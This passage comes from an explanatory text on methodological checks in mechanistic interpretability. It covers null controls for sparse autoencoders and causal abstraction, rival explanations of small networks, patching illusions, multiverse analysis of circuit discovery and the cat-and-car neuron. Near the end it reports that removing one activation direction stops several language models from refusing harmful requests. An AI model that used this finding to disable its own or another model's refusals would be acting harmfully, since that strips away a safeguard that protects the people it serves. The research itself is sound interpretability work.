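The control can also target the autoencoder instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained language model and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. One version fixed the directions that the features stand for, and another fixed the part that determines when each feature is active. A softer version let the directions move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

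These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for the readability of their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 in a test of how well single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The softer version's allowance of 37 degrees leaves more room for learning than the word "random" suggests, so it is a weaker control than the other two. Even so, the scores were nearly the same whether or not an autoencoder could learn its features freely.

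Korznikov and colleagues also tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations, for which the true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a rare feature.

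### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Claims about algorithms rest on interventions, which should be less likely to mislead than probes or explanations of features. Causal abstraction is a common way to test such claims. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks one of its intermediate results, and looks for a part of the activations that plays the same role. In the indirect-object task, the intermediate result might be the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the names appear in the order A, B, B, so the answer is A, "Juana".

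The researcher then patches that part of the activations from a sentence with one order into a sentence with the other. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should switch to the other name. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The relevant information is usually spread across many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that the part carrying this information can be isolated and swapped. Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions, which amount to rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, and some evidence suggests that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly.

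Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, a match is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task, under a few further conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that in every layer some activations lead to each possible answer. Roughly, a complex enough map can recognise the exact input from its activations, work out what the algorithm would answer, and write in activations that make the remaining layers give that answer. The match then comes from the map's computation, though the researcher attributes it to the network.

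Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the indirect-object task, maps made of small reversible neural networks reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. Another task gives two pairs of vectors and asks whether the vectors are equal within both pairs or within neither. There, the most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy on small networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

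Linear maps were more reliable. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the indirect-object task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so they are not entirely reliable.

A further experiment considerably weakens the case against causal abstraction. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the complex map failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also did reasonably well. The random network's perfect score had evidently depended on names already used to train the map. Testing on new kinds of input therefore exposed a false finding that was not apparent from the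 original accuracy figure alone, although Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for how complex a map should be allowed to be.

### Choosing what to compare with

One objection to null controls is that a random network does carry information about its inputs, so finding some there is not an error. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on a random network may accurately describe the network's simple processing. In their experiments with artificial data, a random two-layer network preserved some of the sparse structure of its input and could make unstructured noise look sparser.

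The objection is correct. The activations of a random BERT still contain information about sentiment, so the control matters for the claim that BERT has learned to represent sentiment, which depends on the difference between the trained and random models. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers, as in the experiment with place names, separates what the vocabulary contributes from what the layers add.

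The choice of random network can also affect the result of the check. Heap and colleagues found that random weights matched to the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's actual starting weights did. The task affects the result too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the 2018 test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, passed. A control can therefore make a working method appear to fail if the task produces too little difference between the trained and random networks.

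A more basic difficulty is that a random network differs from a trained one in almost every respect. If a probe for truth does better on a trained language model than on a random one, the reason may only be that the trained model has learned English. Analysts can choose controls that remove less:

| Control | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random later layers | Everything after the embeddings is random | Whether the layers add anything to the information in the words |
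| One random block | A single block of layers is random | Whether the finding depends on that part of the network |
| Earlier checkpoint | A copy saved partway through training replaces the finished model | Whether the mechanism appears when the ability does |
| Shuffled labels | The labels are in random order | Whether the probe succeeds by memorising its examples |
| Random rotation | The activations at one layer undergo a random rotation | Whether the finding depends on particular neurons or directions |
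| New kinds of input | The test uses names or topics absent from training | Whether the method has fitted its examples instead of the network |

The choice of control depends on the claim. Randomly rotating the activations is useful when the claim concerns one particular neuron, but useless for a linear probe that the analyst retrains afterwards, because the probe can rotate with the activations. For a circuit, the analyst can check whether it does better than random sets of components of the same size from the trained network.

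Computing time also limits the choice of control. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so testing a single layer against 20 random networks would occupy that processor for ten days. Méloux and colleagues reply that several controls, including rotations and single random blocks, need at most one pass through the network per input. That is true of the controls, but an analysis that involves training an autoencoder must repeat the training for each run of the control.

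Passing the control proves little, and Méloux and colleagues call it "a low bar". In the invented example, a probe for common belief would beat the random copies just as a probe for truth would, no matter how many copies the analyst made.

A failed control does not show that the mechanism is absent. The sentiment probes did not distinguish the trained BERT from its random copies, but they used only an average over each sentence, which may blur information about sentiment that the network holds at particular words. The failure means only that this method, on these inputs, gives no evidence of a learned mechanism. Showing that the network has none would require a method that has already detected such a mechanism in a network known to contain it.

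## Checking whether a different mechanism fits the same evidence

A method can pass every null control and still point to the wrong mechanism, because a second mechanism may produce the same evidence. The smallest example is exclusive or, which takes two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, and returns yes when exactly one of them is yes. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the two procedures go through these steps:

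| A | B | A or B | A and B | Output of the first procedure | A without B | B without A | Output of the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give identical outputs, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart, but their intermediate values differ. Halfway through, the first procedure has different values for "neither" and "both" but the same value for "only A" and "only B". The second has the reverse pattern. Anyone who can read the intermediate values on all four inputs can tell which procedure is running.

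In a neural network, however, a researcher first has to decide which activations count as a yes. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is 0 when neither is yes, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if activations above 0.5 count as yes, and "A and B" if only those above 1.5 do. Both interpretations fit everything the neuron does.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

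Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, set out to measure how often different explanations fit the same evidence. They fix the behaviour to explain, the kind of explanation and the tests it must pass. They call the explanation identifiable if only one candidate passes.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or without error. The network is small enough that they could go through every candidate explanation. Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways, and they tried both.

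The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed the exclusive-or function perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

The second way is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, using the swapping test from causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one of them fitted perfectly, and each algorithm fitted in at least one place.

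The totals exaggerate the disagreement about procedure, because Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. The more troubling result is that both algorithms fit. Sutter and colleagues had shown that any algorithm can fit if the map from activations to the algorithm's steps may be arbitrarily complex, but here interpreting a circuit only required choosing where to divide each neuron's activations.

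When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The counts for the wider networks are too low because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. A model that uses the same neurons for many tasks may therefore have fewer possible explanations than one that does a single task.

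The networks in these experiments are tiny, and the exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs on which to test an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in stricter tests that also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

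### Two explanations of how a network combines shuffles

The conflicting studies that Lan and colleagues cite in arguing for auditing examined a slightly larger network, with one hidden layer. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, written ρ(*a*), to each shuffle *a* so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

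tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, *c*⁻¹ exactly undoes the two shuffles, and the sum takes its largest possible value.

Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with several kinds of evidence. Scores calculated from two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The network's encodings of its inputs were almost entirely combinations of entries from those matrices. The researchers could also recover the matrix of the combined shuffle from the neurons. Removing the part of the activations corresponding to the larger family raised the network's training loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that the account treats as irrelevant did no harm.

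Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron received only a few distinct values from each input. All the shuffles that produced the same value formed a coset, such as all shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 3.

A neuron can use cosets to check where a card ends up. Suppose it checks whether the card that starts in place 1 finishes in place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some middle place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five places it is. The second shuffle brings some card to place 5 from a middle place, and the neuron receives the number for that place with its sign reversed. The two numbers cancel exactly when the middle places are the same, meaning the card from place 1 has finished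 in place 5. Otherwise the total is positive or negative. Neurons of this type output zero when their total is negative, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed is needed for those cases. One of the two is active whenever the card did not reach place 5, so the network can find the answer by elimination.

Stander and colleagues found the coset pattern in more than 99% of neurons across 228 networks, 128 of which worked with five cards and 100 with six. When they removed the few neurons without it, 126 of the 128 five-card networks kept the same accuracy. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. For example, the outputs would match the matrix formula even if the network only counted how many cosets two shuffles share, because that count correlates with the formula.

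Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that produces both patterns. In the more important of the two matrix families, the five places correspond to five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. The matrix of a shuffle moves these arrows onto one another just as the shuffle moves the cards. A neuron's value is how far one arrow extends along a fixed direction. It is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and it is the same for all shuffles that send the arrow to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had found. Any five numbers that add up to zero, including 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, can be the neuron's values for the five arrows.

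Each earlier study was right about the individual neurons but did not fully explain how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the neurons receive one set of values rather than another that would also cancel, and had left out a term that the network adds to its outputs. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons cover all 25 pairs of arrows with the same fixed direction, and proved that, for this family, the score is highest for the right answer. Their account also explains why networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common family needs 5 arrows, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

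### Interventions that could not separate the explanations

Stander and colleagues had tested their account with interventions, and every result came out as they predicted. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no cosets that a network could use, apart from trivial ones. The results were nevertheless similar:

| Intervention | Accuracy on shuffles (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
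|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace negative totals by their absolute value instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had considered this strange, and the matrix account did not predict it. But the same thing happens in a network that cannot use cosets, so it is not evidence for cosets. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result, and a successful prediction is weak evidence if nobody has worked out what the rivals predict.

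Wu and colleagues therefore used a more demanding test, in which an explanation has to yield a guarantee about the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated the margin by which it scored the right answer above the next best one. They then calculated the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised network's. The real network must be right on any pair of shuffles where the margin exceeds that difference, so the share of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Testing all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, but an explanation that captures real structure should make it possible to guarantee a minimum with less computation.

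Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles. They used their explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic. But many of the networks for which their own explanation gave no good guarantee departed from it in ways they could identify, such as using different directions for different pairs of arrows. All 100 networks had both of the patterns that the earlier studies reported, but the fuller explanation held for only about half.

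### Backup components and dormant pathways

Interventions can also mislead when they change how the rest of the network works. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, disabling the name movers has only a small effect. That result alone doesn't show whether the name movers contribute very little or contribute most of the effect until the backup heads replace them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) relates the backup heads to the Hydra effect, described by McGrath and colleagues in 2023, in which later layers of a language model compensate for a disabled earlier one. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by measuring what the name movers contribute before disabling them and checking whether the contributions of other heads change afterwards. They can also disable the suspected backups at the same time. Without these steps, a removal test may make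 an important component look unimportant.

Patching can cause the opposite mistake, in which the researcher credits the network with a mechanism it does not normally use. In an invented example, a network with three neurons copies its input into the first and third, and the second is always 0. The output is the first neuron plus twice the second, so the third has no effect on it. With an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

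A researcher looking for a direction that carries the input settles on one that combines the second and third neurons in equal parts. Their sum is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second, so the direction does track the input. To patch it from the second run into the first, the researcher adds 2 to each neuron, which raises the sum from 1 to 5. The activations become (1, 2, 3), and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The patch has changed the answer exactly as it would if the network used this direction, although the network uses the first neuron, which the patch did not change. The patch took its information from the third neuron, which does not affect the output, and changed the output through the second, which is normally silent.

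In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a subspace (one direction or a small set of directions within the activations) can activate a dormant pathway in this way, producing a kind of interpretability illusion. Their warning applied to methods that train a direction to make the patch succeed, because training may find such a combination as readily as the real pathway. In the example, the researcher could expose the illusion by patching the second and third neurons separately, since neither patch changes the output. The developers of one such method replied in 2024 that the directions it finds still allow researchers to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each side expected of an explanation. A direction that works may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but the claim that the model uses that direction in normal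 operation needs further evidence.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

All these cases involve several competing explanations of one network. Networks that perform equally well can also have different mechanisms, so a correct explanation of one can be wrong for another.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update their internal units as they go. Each network had six units and learned to output, after every digit in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. To find the units that hold this information, the researchers replaced the activations of a group of units with that group's activations on a different string. If the group holds the information, the network's later answers should follow the other string. The researchers tried every possible group and defined circuit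 size as the number of units in the smallest group for which the swap worked more than 90% of the time.

All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. The circuit had two units in ten of them, three units in nineteen, and four in one.

Language models differed in the same way on indirect object identification. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for a successful swap, while five models of the same design, trained with different random seeds, needed two each. The count of three does not conflict with the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues reported, because the swap replaces only the head outputs that carry the answer at the last word, not the earlier heads that detect which name appears twice.

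The circuit's size also depends on the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 95%, one model's circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. A claim that a circuit has three heads therefore applies to a particular network, at a particular point in its training, under a particular threshold.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without identifying it. Sun and Toneva make altered copies of each model by changing components that do not affect the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own copies more closely than the other model's activations do. The score is 0 if the model's own activations are always the closer match, and 1 if the comparison cannot tell the models apart.

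Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known mechanisms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and built 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same procedure had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding networks. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models and Pythia models averaged 0.13 when compared with each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva relied on those studies to know which components of these models they could safely change, so their test on the language models is not an independent check.

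### Neuron groups with interchangeable parts

Even within one model and for one question, more than one set of components may be able to produce the answer. Yavuz started from a demonstration in which researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire gave a language model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary, and whether a different group would work as well.

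Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and gave them to three small language models. For each question a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

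Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, which Yavuz measured by the gap between the logits of the right and the intermediate answer. When the gap was below 4, there were separate alternatives in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was larger. One plausible reason is that many groups have enough effect to close a small gap. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, and because the questions differed in other ways. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it may have missed alternatives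 elsewhere in the model.

In another experiment, on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that the model depended on but that carried no detectable information about the question. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a different capital question changed little. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. The random-neuron control could not reveal this, because it only shows that the selected neurons matter more than others.

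### Which claims a finite experiment can settle

These results do not make every mechanism claim unprovable. Whether an experiment can settle a claim depends on the networks for which the claim would be false. *Same behavior, different mechanism* expresses this as a minimum number of interventions:

*n* ≥ log(1/*α*) ÷ *D*\*

Here *α* is the accepted probability of asserting a false claim, and *n* is the average number of interventions needed by any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim. *D*\* measures how well one intervention distinguishes, on average, the actual network from the closest network for which the claim is false, given the best choice among the permitted experiments. With *α* at 0.05, the logarithm is about 3, so if *D*\* is 0.01, the experiment needs at least about 300 interventions on average. If *D*\* is 0, some network for which the claim is false would give the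 same results in every permitted experiment, so those experiments cannot identify the mechanism.

The paper's example compares two four-unit networks. In one, the units feed signals back to each other, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain. After a fixed delay, their outputs are statistically identical for every input, so *D*\* is 0 for anyone who can test only inputs and outputs at that delay. Also recording one internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

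Claims close to a threshold take more data to check. Suppose a researcher wants to show that some set of attention heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 91% rather than 92%, the gap is half as large and the experiment needs roughly four times as many interventions. The usual shortcut is to test every candidate on the same batch of prompts and report any that clears the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut still confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The best of many noisy scores tends to look better than it is. A statistical procedure that accounted for the number of candidates made no such mistake in 3,600 trials.

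The researchers then tried the approach on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: indirect object identification, recalling a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they registered a claim that at most *k* heads suffice, the candidate sets of heads, and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims.

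Showing that some small set of heads suffices takes only one example, even if other sets would also work. Showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions per model for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. The researchers confirmed all 118 claims of this second kind that they tested. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together fixed the exact size of the circuit. In one family of models, size again did not follow from performance. All the models in it recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

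The same method worked for a claim about safety. In five models, 120 to 200 queries were enough to confirm that there is a direction whose removal from the activations makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. This confirms that removing a single direction is enough to disable refusal on requests of this kind, but it does not show that only one direction has this effect, or what the model computes in order to refuse.

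The claims researchers can settle this way name a model, a type of input, a threshold and a specific intervention. Broader claims, such as "the network implements this algorithm", are false for many more networks, some of which may pass every test anyone has thought of. Wu and colleagues came closest to establishing a broader claim, but for fewer than half of their small networks. They had full access to the parameters, and mathematicians completely understand the task they used.

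The research team with the truth direction is in a similar position. It could confirm that removing some direction makes the model fail on a stated set of true-or-false questions, and that result would hold even if other teams found different directions. The team's claim to have found "the" truth direction is harder to justify, because it implies that there is only one. Researchers can test every pair of heads in a model, but they cannot test every direction because there are infinitely many.

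## Checking whether the result depends on the analyst or on the inputs tried

Because nobody can test every direction in a network, a research team must choose which layers to search, which prompts to use, what to replace removed activations with, and what counts as success. Another competent team might choose differently. If the two teams report different mechanisms, a reader has little reason to rely on either report, even if both analyses passed their null controls.

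Even a single score depends on such decisions. The indirect-object circuit's 87% faithfulness score might have been different if Wang and colleagues had set the other heads to zero, or copied in activations from an altered prompt, instead of using averages. In a 2024 survey of such options, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

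### One task, 15,840 analyses

Psychologists measure this dependence with multiverse analysis, in which they run every version of an analysis that a competent researcher could defend and report how the results vary. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to circuit discovery, the automated search for the connections in a network that produce a behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts using the same software on the same network would give compatible accounts of it.

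The network was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. A circuit in this study is a set of connections between components, out of 32,491 in the whole network. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published software:

- the objective by which the search ranks connections (seven options);
- the replacement for a removed connection's signal (seven);
- the kind of altered prompt, for replacements that need one (four);
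- the metric that scores a finished circuit (four);
- the threshold that the score has to reach, which determines the circuit's size (three);
- the version of the prompts (two);
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts (five).

Two of the replacements need no altered prompt, so the options make 18,480 combinations. Every run with one of the objectives crashed because of a software fault, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold.

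The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The main version gives the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale registered the plan and the criteria for judging the results before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

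To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the probability that two combinations, picked at random, give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of combinations that gave a particular statement, the sum runs over the nine statements, and *N* is 7,561. The result was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if all nine statements had been equally common. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

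Mahale proposes that a claim is stable enough to file only if its most common version accounts for a set share of the combinations, and tried shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The main statement failed all three because its most common version accounted for 41.1%. A much vaguer statement, written for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible versions, also failed all three, at 72.9%.

### Why the analyses disagreed

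Standardising one choice would not have solved the problem. Mahale recalculated the disagreement as it would be if every analyst made the same decision on one point and remained free on the others:

| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement signal | 70.1% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompt | 70.9% |
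| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric did the most to make the statements agree, although the metric accounted for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. The replacement signal and the altered prompt together accounted for 78.8%. A standards body that decided what to standardise based on variation in circuit size could easily make the wrong choice.

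Circuit size made a larger difference than any of the seven choices. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5%, and it was 27.1% when the statement also left size out. Size matters so much because the two most common statements come largely from circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 combinations that selected 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the same statement, which was "early layers, distributed", judging from the published counts. They make up 87% of the combinations that gave it. Another 2,492 combinations selected only ten connections.

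Much of the headline disagreement is therefore between analyses that drew very different boundaries around the circuit. Mahale regards the two most common statements as contradictory, and a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture. But the circuit that Wang and colleagues described runs from early heads that detect the repeated name to late heads that copy the other name, so any statement that names one part of the network as dominant will leave out something true about this task.

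The 27% figure also needs care because it includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, disagreement ranged from 34% to 58%.

As a null control, Mahale drew random sets of connections of the same sizes and ran them through the same program. At fixed size, the random circuits disagreed 42.3% of the time and the real ones 27.5%, so circuit discovery does better than random selection. The difference is clearest for circuits of 20 to 200 connections, where real circuits disagreed 34% to 58% of the time and random ones 64% to 73%.

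Random sets of 1,000 or more connections touch every component in the network, so they always produce the same statement. Before Mahale separated the circuits by size, this made random circuits look steadier than real ones (67.7% against 73.2%). The proposed test therefore has a weakness, because a claim can be perfectly stable just by being too vague to vary.

### When different circuits may be harmless

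Bayat Makou and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. They changed the statistical properties of the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. They call the apparent difference "phantom specialisation". On this view, the search returns one of several equivalent circuits, so it is not worrying when analysts find different ones.

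Mahale's circuits differed in structure, with the typical pair sharing only 4% of their connections. To test whether they behaved equivalently, Mahale used Bayat Makou and colleagues' own measures and compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, meaning the agreement was barely better than chance. The circuits were right about equally often but on different sentences, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

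That evidence is weaker than the low kappa suggests. Average accuracy ranged from about 51%, which is what guessing between two names would give, to 95%. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero, whatever mechanism the full network uses, and at 95% accuracy kappa depends on a small number of errors. The test shows that many of Mahale's circuits are poor substitutes for one another, but it doesn't refute Bayat Makou and colleagues' account of circuits that do the task well. The two studies also varied different things, the inputs in one and mainly the analyst's settings in the other.

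A further limit is that the 73.2% includes ten-connection circuits with accuracy near 51%, which can't do the task and which few analysts would report. They survived partly because the filter was uneven. It rejected only 13 of 3,960 combinations that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the researcher removes the circuit, but 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, combinations using comprehensiveness made up 52% of the survivors instead of the planned 25%.

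Mahale designed the program that turns circuits into statements. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed changed the disagreement only slightly, to between 70% and 77%, but leaving size out of the statement reduced it to 57%. The study also covers one small model and one task, though Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m. For now, the 73% figure applies only to this model, task and program. The finding that the stated location of a behaviour can depend on defensible settings is better supported, because it held when Mahale fixed the circuits' size and left size out of the statement.

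### The neuron for cats and cars

Analysts choose inputs as well as settings. Researchers usually name a neuron or feature based on the inputs that activate it most, so the name depends on which examples they looked at and what those examples seemed to have in common.

The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described it as responding to two unrelated things, the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* stated that, as far as anyone could tell,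 cats and cars shared no underlying feature and merely happened to activate the same neuron.

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original claim, changed his mind in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field had misread its main examples of superposition, including this neuron. By his account, quoted in thezvi's commentary *I Can See Everything*, he opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He saw a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

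Other images support the new reading. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These examples help because the two readings predict different results for them. For instance, a neuron for V shapes should respond to the corner of a pool table, but a neuron for cats and cars should not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face. This is less informative, since a dobermann is neither a cat nor a car and its face is not pointed in the relevant sense.

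A more careful test would include images of cats with no visible V, such as a round-faced cat or one seen from behind. It would also include cat legs, which the AISafety.info text lists among the things that activate the neuron and which do not obviously form a V. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature. That claim is more modest than "a V-shape neuron" and easier to reconcile with all the images.

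### Counting the neurons with one meaning

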